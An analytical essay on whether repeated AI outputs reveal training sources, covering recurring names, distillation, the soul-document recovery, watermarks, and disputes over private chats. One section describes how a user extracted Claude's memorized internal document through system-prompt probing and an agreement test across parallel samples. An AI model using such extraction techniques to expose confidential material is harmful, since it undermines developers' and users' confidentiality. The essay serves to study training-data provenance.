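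The loss of diversity in post-training depends on the data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked three versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data. When the example answers came from only two other models, diversity dropped steeply in the first stage. With broader sources, the sharpest drop came later, in preference training. Collapse is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate.

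One experiment suggests that the particular name a model repeats may matter little. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and model variants. In one condition, they gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent character names and told it not to use them. Other names then became common. Google's Gemma 3 used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid clichés used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Llama 3.3, which seldom names its characters, used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times.

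The ban reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from about 7% to under 2%. But 73 characters in one batch of stories were called Zephyrine. An author whose heroine has that name might have concluded from the batch that Meta had trained Llama on the book, even though the model had hardly used the name before the researchers banned its usual choices.

### What OpenAI found behind the goblins

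Outsiders can rarely test these explanations on a commercial model, so OpenAI's account of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins is useful. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't alarmed until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common and staff investigated the cause.

Four kinds of internal records settled the question:

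1. Usage logs showed which personality each user had selected. Responses with the "Nerdy" personality contained about 78 times as many goblins each as the rest of ChatGPT's. A fashion picked up from the internet should have been spread more evenly.
2. Records of reward training let staff compare answers to the same task with and without the creatures, which exposed the reward for nerdy style as the one that favored goblins.
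3. Samples from successive points in training showed goblins increasing at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit was spreading beyond the personality that had earned the reward.
4. The example answers for GPT-5.5, when staff searched them, contained the creatures too.

Reusing a model's answers as training examples helps explain why the habit continued after its cause was removed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and its mentions of goblins increased again even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

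The search also uncovered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.

OpenAI says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests the habit spread from the personality training, but this evidence is much better than any outsider could have had. Users could see that mentions of goblins were increasing, and a few might have noticed the connection with the Nerdy setting. But they couldn't see the reward scores or the example answers, so they couldn't have ruled out a fantasy novel as the source.

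### Elara Voss and her relatives

Nobody has published a comparable account of "Elara Voss", the name chatbots often give the heroine of a science fiction story. The earliest example Read found was an August 2023 post from an account that shared AI-generated stories. When Read wrote about the name in 2025, Amazon listed 62 books by an author called Elara Voss, including word-search puzzles, romances and a travel guide to Kraków.

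Read discusses two possible sources, both of them characters in online games that fans have written an enormous amount about. *World of Warcraft* has a Lilian Voss, and an Elara Dorne appears in *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. Two people who examined Gemma's internal workings found that the features active when it generates character names were closely linked to a feature for text about *World of Warcraft*.

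This account of where the parts came from is reasonable, but the evidence for either source is weak. Neither game contains the full name. Games and novels have so many characters that a search for an Elara or a Voss was likely to succeed whatever the true origin. Elara is also a moon of Jupiter, which would suit science fiction. The link inside Gemma shows that the model associates fantasy names with a fantasy game, but it would probably do so even if it had learned "Voss" elsewhere.

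Another lead comes from Hamilton and Mimno's counts, in which "Elara" is about 90 times as common in OLMo 3's post-training stories as in the fiction in its pretraining data. The counts don't show how the name got into those stories. It may have come from the output of earlier models, which would fit Read's suspicion that models learn from one another.

Other names are specific enough to identify a family of models. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini 30 prompts to invent one expert and 30 to invent a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about one expert and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. Claude most often named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. GPT named Elara Voss in up to 23% of answers but didn't regularly pair her with anyone.

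Brzozowski and Chung argue that Claude's two characters, Vasquez and Chen, appear together far more often than chance would predict. The evidence for this is weak in Claude Sonnet 4, the version with the strongest habit. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its answers about pairs and Chen in 30%, so chance would put them together in 18% of answers, and they appeared together in 23%. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions of Claude, where they appeared together 26 times, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

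How often a model repeats a name also changes from version to version. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers about one person and in 6% of Sonnet 4.6's. The paper attributes the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer. That is possible, but different training data could have had the same effect. The decline was also uneven, and with 30 prompts per version, a measured rate of 23% could easily reflect a true rate of 10% or 40%.

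Rates also depend heavily on the prompt, so a claim that a model keeps producing a name means little without the prompt that was used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used the name Marcus Chen in the 30 answers about a single expert. Brzozowski and Chung report that in the test from *AI Names*, the same model gave that name to a software developer 100 times out of 100.

These invented people now appear widely on the web, which makes it harder to find out where a name came from. Zenodo, a research repository operated by CERN, holds 1,655 records of papers attributed to two nonexistent journals. Brzozowski and Chung collected the records by searching for the journals, and the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. Most of the records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Someone looking for the origin of the name could easily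 mistake an Elena Vasquez paper dated 2021 for a source of Claude's habit of using the name, when the paper is probably a product of that habit.

### Habits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, known as synthetic data. This is called distillation when the purpose is to copy a stronger model's abilities. The new model can also learn the habits of the model that wrote the text.

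The best-documented case is a character called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents written by Claude to make them believe false facts about five subjects: baking cakes, drug approval, code review, abortion politics in Kansas and Roman concrete. Dr. Rodriguez kept appearing as the expert, whatever the subject, in the outputs of all four models they tested, which were made by Google, Meta and Alibaba.

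The researchers started each output with a vague word such as "The" and compared the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's to bring out what fine-tuning had added. At their default setting, the score for each possible next token is the fine-tuned probability squared, divided by the original probability. A token whose probability rose from 0.4% to 4% in fine-tuning therefore scores 0.4, which is higher than the 0.2 scored by a token with a 20% probability in both models.

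Because the method amplifies differences, it exaggerates how often ordinary users would see the name Dr. Rodriguez. She appeared in 3 to 40 of 50 outputs, depending on the model and subject. The training documents confirmed the finding, as she appears in 24.6% to 56.0% of the texts on four of the subjects. The cake baking result is puzzling because she appears in only 0.5% of those documents but 49% of the outputs. As with the lighthouses, how often a name appears in the output is a poor guide to how often it appears in the data.

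Models from three unrelated companies all produced the name Elena Rodriguez, and the source they shared was Claude's writing. A novelist whose heroine has that name could have mistaken the repetition for strong evidence of a shared human source.

Whole styles can pass between models in the same way. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A program could tell the two apart with 96.5% accuracy before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% afterwards, where guessing would score 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a program could then tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. So the style of the fine-tuned models came largely from whichever model had written their examples.

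Some models name the wrong company when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models, which named OpenAI most often. Distillation may explain some of these cases, but so could text collected from the web. The web has been full of chatbot transcripts since late 2022, and in many of them ChatGPT introduces itself as OpenAI's model. A developer who collected web pages in the ordinary way would have picked up plenty of these without sending OpenAI a request.

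The Chinese company iFlytek also attributed the similarities to a common dataset when users questioned the origins of its Spark model, according to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024). The same paper lists a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin model. Google had little reason to distill Baidu's model, so Chinese web text picked up in training seems a likelier cause.

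A model's correct answer about who made it is also weak evidence about its training data. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested models for confusion about their identity. Phi-4, which Microsoft built largely on data from GPT models, did not show the most confusion, apparently because its developers had curated the data about its identity. The paper also notes that a model can make up a maker. Confusion about identity is therefore a reason to examine a model's training data, but developers can remove it with a little data cleaning, and it can appear without distillation.

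### Similar ideas in different styles

In the largest study of convergence between models, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For answers from the same model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

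Some of the matches were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began phone-case advertisements with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a motto, two models gave the same three-part slogan about success, wealth and transformation, though both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

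The similarity scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they appear. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

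When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody knows what share of them would do so if given the same prompt. The researchers tried to find out with a small survey but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the responses came from language models.

Models that share so many ideas are still easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a program to identify which model wrote an answer. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in every answer lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, so much of the signal was in which words the models used. Accuracy stayed above 91% after another model paraphrased the answers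 or translated them into Chinese.

More recent models differ just as visibly. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compare a model's style to an idiolect, one person's habits of speech. Six models that they tested in 2026 on the same prompts ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 contractions, such as "don't", per million words.

These findings are compatible. Similarity scores mostly measure what an answer is about, while a program that identifies models can use small differences in how often they choose common words. In the lighthouse stories, for example, the models use the same setting but different names.

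An odd output that many people receive is therefore better evidence of which model they used, or of which model wrote some of that model's training data, than of which author invented it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models to name the company behind a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other companies, the models they tested were right at most 35% of the time. They usually attributed texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to GPT.

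Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason, which would mean that the models were recognizing the teacher. Resemblance alone can't establish that distillation happened, or which model learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their program's options, the program assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. Someone who didn't know how Microsoft had made Phi-4 might have concluded that ChatGPT had learned from it.

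Brzozowski told 404 Media, in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that the names might soon stop identifying particular models, because text containing them is flooding the web and ending up in the training data of every developer that collects data there.

Models do learn the styles of individual people. Desai and colleagues also showed models texts by people and asked who wrote them. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. A correct answer suggests that the model's training data included other writing by that person, but doesn't show that it included the text in question. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, though those reviews had never been public.

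## When has repetition correctly revealed training material?

The best-documented success involves Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On release day, a user named Richard Weiss was trying to recover the model's system prompt, and some answers included a section called "soul_overview" that described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. When Weiss regenerated the answer ten times, the only change was one dropped parenthetical remark, according to the account quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) in *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document*. The section had at first looked like an invention, because recent Claude models had often made up parts of their system prompts.

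Ten long answers rarely match by chance. Suppose each answer has 1,000 tokens and the model gives the most likely token a probability of 99.9% at every position. All ten answers would consist entirely of those tokens only about once in 22,000 tries. Unless the temperature was very low, ten matching answers of that length mean that the model gave nearly every token a probability close to 100%.

### The agreement test

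Weiss then used agreement among outputs, sampled at temperature 0, to decide which text to trust. According to Potkalitsky's *What We Learned When Claude's Soul Document Leaked*, Weiss ran several copies of the model in parallel from the same point and kept a continuation only when enough of them produced it.

At that setting a model always picks its most probable token, but the copies can still differ. When two tokens are almost equally probable, tiny differences in how the computers do the arithmetic can change which one is picked, and the copies then diverge. The test therefore measures whether one token is clearly the most probable at each step, which would be true of a stock phrase as well as a memorized text.

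The result is persuasive because agreement stopped at the apparent end of the document. Weiss reported that 20 parallel continuations past that point reached no consensus, even when each was only five tokens long. A model improvising in a corporate style should have been about as consistent just after the apparent end as just before it.

Some sections also came out word for word the same after different conversations, and another user recovered matching sections. The second user was drawing on the same weights, but the match rules out the possibility that Weiss's own conversations had supplied the text.

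The published system prompt for Opus 4.5 couldn't have supplied the recovered document either, since the prompt has fewer than 3,500 tokens and the document had about 14,000, according to a later comparison in *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Weiss still couldn't rule out consistent hallucination, an invention so probable that the model produces it every time. At that stage, it was well established that the model repeated the text, and a training document was the most likely cause.

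Within days, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, the stage that uses example answers. She added that staff had come to call it the "soul doc". This explains the odd section title, since the model had picked up an internal nickname that an outsider would have had no reason to guess.

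Askell's statement traced the habit to training on one identifiable document. The question of permission never arose, because Anthropic had written the document itself.

The case is less encouraging for a novelist than it looks, because few novels are repeated in training as much as this document may have been. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company uses the later version of the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write more training data, including material meant to help the model learn the document. If Anthropic handled the earlier version in a similar way, Opus 4.5 was trained repeatedly on the same text and discussions of it.

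### How accurate the recovered text was

Askell described the recoveries as mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published a revised version of the document as a "constitution", which allowed a fuller check. The constitution has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as the recovered text. Anthropic employees wrote on the forum LessWrong that it kept almost all of the earlier content, with some copyediting, and added a lot of new material.

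The published text is an imperfect check on the recovered one, because one of the employees also said that Opus 4.5 had been trained on an earlier version. Where the two texts differ, the model may have reproduced the text incorrectly, or Anthropic may have changed the wording.

Some of the matches are nonetheless extremely close. *Claude 4.5 Opus Soul Document Diff* compares two users' recoveries, and both contain the same 100-word paragraph on why helpfulness matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has the same paragraph with two differences. It changes "for both" to "both for" and corrects "ways that … treats them" to "treat them". The grammatical error is also a small piece of evidence. It probably came from Anthropic's draft, because a fluent model improvising a paragraph would be unlikely to make it.

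Elsewhere the two recoveries part ways. The table compares three passages on which they disagree with each other and one on which they agree.

| Passage | The two recovered versions | Published in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI; or AI that is safe, beneficial and understandable | Ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI |
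| What a "brilliant friend" with expert knowledge also does | Doesn't charge or require an appointment; or helps for free at any time | Knows when to refer you to someone else |
| Example of a business restricting Claude | Use only formal English; or avoid violence on a children's education service | An airline forbids discussion of the weather |
| Claude's commercial role | Both: the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue | Central to Anthropic's commercial success |

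In the first three rows, the two recoveries differ from each other and from the published text. The simplest explanation is that the model had stored the surrounding text well but these details badly, and filled the gaps with something plausible. Weiss had noticed this in the sentence about the mission, where the wording after "develop" varied a lot between samples while the rest of the paragraph usually stayed the same. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning about which parts not to trust. One of the two recoveries also repeats several of its opening sentences much later, probably because of a model error.

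It is harder to tell whether the model also made consistent errors. Some readers have argued, citing two examples, that it did and that the text it recalled included passages Anthropic never wrote.

The first is the word "revenue", which appears six times in the recovered text by Potkalitsky's count, whereas the opening of the published document refers to commercial success. But Potkalitsky also quotes Dave Orr of Anthropic, who explained that such wording in the recovered text may have been what worked well in training. Orr would be unlikely to explain the wording this way if Anthropic hadn't written it, so the original probably mentioned revenue and Anthropic later rephrased it.

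The second example is sexual content, which the recovered text reportedly listed first among the things a business could permit Claude to produce. Both recoveries and the published document describe explicit content as "default off" in almost identical sentences, and the published document says businesses can adjust such defaults within Anthropic's policies. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* also lists explicit content among the things the recovered text lets businesses adjust. This is evidence against skeptics' claim that the original can't have included such a permission because Anthropic's terms of service forbid it. However, the published list of behaviors a business can switch on doesn't include sexual content. A more specific sentence, about adult platforms that verify their users' ages, is in only one of the two recoveries, so it doesn't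 pass the agreement test.

Neither example shows that the model reliably produced a false passage. Settling this would require the version Opus 4.5 was trained on, which at least one LessWrong reader asked to see for this reason.

Repeated samples could still, in principle, all contain the same error. If later training altered the stored text, every copy of the model would produce the same altered version. Agreement among samples is therefore good evidence of what the model has stored, but that can differ from what its developer wrote.

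### What open models write without a subject

Another kind of repetition appears when a model is given no subject. In August 2025, AI researcher Jack Morris generated 10 million samples this way from gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had just released publicly. Most of the samples dealt with mathematics and programming. The model generated and tried to solve the same programming problem about dominoes more than 5,000 times.

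That rate, one sample in 2,000, is remarkably high for a single problem, given everything else a model could write about. Morris inferred that reward training on reasoning tasks had heavily shaped the model. Consistent with this, OpenAI said that gpt-oss's training text focused on science, technology and coding, and that post-training used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason.

No one has traced the domino problem to its source. OpenAI could have used it as a training task many times, or the model could have combined many similar exercises into it, since domino puzzles are common in programming contests. Only OpenAI's records of the training tasks could show which happened.

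Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran a broader version of the experiment. They generated 256,000 samples, 16,000 from each of 16 open models in four families. The prompts were 36 short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark, and they omitted the formatting that normally tells a model it is in a chat. With that formatting, the models tended to ask what the user wanted to talk about.

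The model families differed in the subjects they wrote about most. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) together made up just over half of the samples from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, compared with 22.7% for Alibaba's Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Meta's Llama wrote literary text most often, in 9.1% of samples. DeepSeek's models produced religious content in 4.6% of samples, compared with 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for gpt-oss. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

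Kwon and Zou also had another model grade the difficulty of the programming samples. It rated 68.2% of those from gpt-oss as advanced or expert, mostly university-level questions about algorithms, compared with 27.6% of those from Llama. This slightly strengthens the case that gpt-oss was trained on hard reasoning problems, because ordinary web pages about programming are mostly simpler.

Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect heavy use of exam data in training. That is a reasonable guess about the kind of material, but it doesn't identify a particular exam, publisher or website. How often a model writes about a subject is also a poor guide to whether that subject is missing from its training data. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that they don't necessarily do worse than the other models on legal benchmarks. A law publisher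 couldn't conclude from the samples that OpenAI hadn't trained on its books.

A few samples seem to point to something more specific. One from DeepSeek was a math question labeled as coming from a human and a solution labeled as coming from "gpt", in a file format people use to share ChatGPT conversations. Kwon and Zou give two explanations. The model may have memorized a real training example, which would mean that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers. Or it may have learned the format and made up the contents. Models can learn a format from public web pages, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

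The same experiment showed that models can repeat inaccurate text. In 6.8% of samples, the model eventually got stuck repeating the same phrase. Some of Llama's and Qwen's repeated phrases contained links to personal social media accounts. Many of these links were invalid. Some may once have worked, but the rest were presumably invented. One sample from Llama did include Facebook and Instagram links that worked in January 2026. Working addresses are hard to guess, so Llama had probably memorized these, but the links had to be tested to distinguish them from the invalid ones.

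### Watermarks, producer tags and subtitle credits

Some training material carries a label identifying its source, and models can learn to reproduce the label. This has happened with pictures, music and speech.

After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users noticed that some of its pictures contained a distorted version of the "Getty Images" watermark. Getty, which licenses stock photographs, concluded that the developer, Stability AI, had trained the model on its photographs, and sued. The training collection was a public list of links, so anyone could look up Getty's pictures in it. Stability AI admitted during the English case that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that some of the generated watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks, though only to a very limited extent and only in early versions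 of the model. (Whether the training was lawful is a separate matter.)

A generated watermark clearly identifies the agency, but it reveals very little about which photographs the model trained on. The model learned Getty's watermark because the same mark appeared on millions of pictures, and any of them could be the source. The watermark is also evidence of how the pictures were obtained. Paying customers receive photographs without it, so a model that draws watermarks learned them from preview copies, much as a model that repeats a misprint found only in a pirated scan of a novel learned it from that scan. It is therefore unlikely that those pictures were licensed from Getty, though whether using them was legal remains an open question.

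A producer tag is a short spoken or sung name that a music producer puts into a recording as a signature. In June 2024, the major record labels sued Suno, a company whose model generates songs from written descriptions. Their complaint described outputs that contained recognizable tags, including the producer CashMoneyAP's. The labels inferred that Suno had trained on commercial recordings. That August, Suno replied that the tens of millions of recordings it had used presumably included some the labels owned, and argued that training on them was fair use.

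The admission confirmed the general inference, but it didn't connect a tag to a particular song. A busy producer puts the same tag on recordings by many artists, and copies of those recordings circulate in videos and on file-sharing sites. The tag is part of the finished recording whether or not a listener bought it, so unlike the stock-photo watermark, it doesn't indicate whether the developer had paid. The labels wrote their prompts to find resemblances, so their examples don't show how often an ordinary user would hear a tag.

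The third example comes from Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. When a recording contains silence or music, Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody said. Users in different countries kept getting subtitle credits. Some got a German line crediting the volunteers of Amara.org, a website where people subtitle videos, and others got a Russian line naming an individual subtitler. Users inferred from these credits that OpenAI had trained Whisper on subtitle files.

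Subtitlers usually put their credits at the end of a video, where there is music or nothing to hear. A model trained on many such files would learn to transcribe silence as a credit. OpenAI's paper on Whisper reports training it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, which supports the inference, but doesn't name any subtitle site. This case is the least fully confirmed of the three, though the text of the credits leaves little room for another origin, because a transcription program is unlikely to produce a line thanking the Amara.org community in several languages without having been trained on it.

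Whisper is also an example of how a credit can be misleading about the exact source. Amara's volunteers subtitle videos hosted elsewhere, and other people copy the subtitle files. We can learn from the credit who wrote some of the subtitles, but not where OpenAI got them or whose videos they belonged to.

### What the confirmed cases have in common

The repetition in the Claude case was convincing in large part because the recovered document was long. It had thousands of tokens, and different users got whole paragraphs in the same order. Researchers who deliberately extract books from models also rely on length and consistent order. Watermarks, tags and credits are much shorter, but they have a fixed form that the owner chose so that they would be recognized.

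All the confirmed repetitions persisted across different contexts. The wording of Claude's document stayed the same when the preceding conversation changed, Getty's watermark appeared in pictures unrelated to photo agencies, and Whisper's credits appeared in transcripts of recordings that nobody had subtitled.

The repeated outputs in these cases also had no other plausible source. No other company had reason to write Anthropic's internal guidance for Claude, and nobody else tags recordings with the name CashMoneyAP. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were just as repetitive, but the word is in common use and could have come from many sources.

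These features are worth looking for, but the list is not a tested method. People publish successes, and someone who regenerates a supposed secret document and gets ten different versions has nothing to post. Weiss investigated further only because the first ten matched. Confirmation was also selective. It depended on an Anthropic employee deciding to comment, on lawsuits that forced companies to answer, or on a training collection that happened to be public. Inferences about a developer that stayed silent would be missing from these cases, whether they were right or wrong. The cases therefore show that repetition can lead to the right source, but not how often it does.

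## Can outputs show that private chats or unpublished work were used?

Some people suspect that a model learned from something they shared with it in confidence, such as a private message, a draft or an unpublished theory. Private material should be easier to trace than a novel, because no review or fan wiki could have supplied it. But people often recognize an idea in an output rather than their own sentences, and someone else may have had the same idea.

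### Iruda's borrowed text messages

Private messages appeared in the replies of Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. Its developer, ScatterLab, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Users complained about racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and some also noticed what looked like real people's names, addresses and bank details.

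The messages came from two other ScatterLab apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, South Korea's privacy regulator found that ScatterLab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies.

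Iruda could therefore repeat a real person's sentence without having memorized it, just as a chatbot that looks up documents can quote one it was never trained on. The replies were good evidence that ScatterLab had put private messages into the system, but they couldn't show that the company had also trained Iruda on billions of others, which came out when the regulator investigated.

ScatterLab had a form of consent, because the login terms of the two apps mentioned "New Service Development", and the company initially insisted that this raised no legal issue. In April 2021 the regulator decided that the phrase was too vague for users to expect their messages to be used in a chatbot. The other person in each conversation may never have seen the terms at all. The regulator found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900. One violation concerned 1,431 messages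 that ScatterLab had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. Users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment as under appeal.

### The enzyme dispute

A dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to judge because it concerns a scientific finding rather than wording. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours.

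Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named it ART, though nobody yet knows what it does.

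Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published its findings. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

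Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre at first raised the concern that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he decided to stop using Claude. In October he told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

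### Training, guidance or the same data

Some evidence supports Mestre's view that people guided the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, according to their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The first phase ran without human intervention, but human reviewers then received the agents' reports, and the scientists directed the later analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". None of this shows that the scientists knew about the Copenhagen work, since they could have drawn on general knowledge of the field. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems."

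Independent discovery is also plausible because the repeats are in the DNA. Anyone searching the same databases could find them, so two scientists could report the same repeats without either copying the other. Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways.

Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while examining the DNA sequences directly. They link this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If so, Claude could have recognized the pattern without seeing Mestre's notes. Training on such notes could still have made the agents more likely to pick this system from thousands of candidates, but the match gives little reason to think so.

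Independent discovery, with people choosing where to search, is the most likely explanation on this evidence. Coincidence would be hard to believe if an arbitrary detail also matched, for example if one of the agents had called the enzymes "jumbotrons". The nickname "soul doc" would have been similarly hard for Claude to guess.

### A similar complaint from a mathematician

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at Dresden University of Technology, makes an argument of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, including one on non-sofic groups, algebraic structures that finite permutations cannot approximate. Thom and his colleagues had discussed their research on the subject with ChatGPT before the announcement. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that Thom was struck by OpenAI's detailed knowledge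 of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to the result.

An unusual method is better evidence than a shared DNA pattern, because there are often several ways to prove a result. But OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun, so the model could have learned the approach from their papers. To make a strong case, Thom would need to identify steps that appeared in the chats but not in the papers and that another mathematician would be unlikely to choose.

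Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether his chats had been in the training data and whether the model could have looked them up while reasoning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026) reports that one of them, Mark Sellke, replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom said the answer covered only direct access to the chats. OpenAI had already said, about another result, that it could not completely rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom objected that removing a name from a chat leaves the mathematical idea intact.

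The other result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Begeek's *OpenAI au cœur d’une polémique sur une découverte mathématique* (2026) reports that a researcher at New York University accused OpenAI of pursuing the same approach after learning of his work. OpenAI disputes this. If people passed on the idea, testing what the model had learned in training would not reveal that they had.

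### Checking the dates

A model cannot have learned something in training if its training ended before anyone shared that material. The relevant date is the end of training, which can be months after the advertised knowledge cutoff. The cutoff usually describes the pretraining data, while post-training may use newer material.

Suppose a user explains an unpublished theory to a chatbot in March, and strangers later get the same theory from two versions of the model:

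| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31 | Knowledge cutoff that the developer later advertises for version B |
| February 20 | Developer finishes training version A |
| March 10 | User explains the theory to version A |
| April 2 | A stranger gets the theory from version A |
| June 30 | Developer finishes training version B |
| July 15 | Another stranger gets the theory from version B |

Training on the March chat cannot explain the April answer but could explain the July one, even though version B's advertised cutoff is in January.

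The user can learn more by giving both versions the same neutral prompt 100 times. If version A produces the theory 12 times and version B 14 times, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the model evidently tended to produce the theory before March. The user may have originally learned the theory from the chatbot.

If version A never produces the theory and version B does so 30 times, something probably changed between February and June. The March chat is a possible cause, but so are a new paper by someone else, a change in post-training and a general improvement in the model's ability. The user could run the same test on similar unpublished ideas that nobody had shared with the chatbot. If version B also produces those more often than version A, the March chat is probably not the cause.

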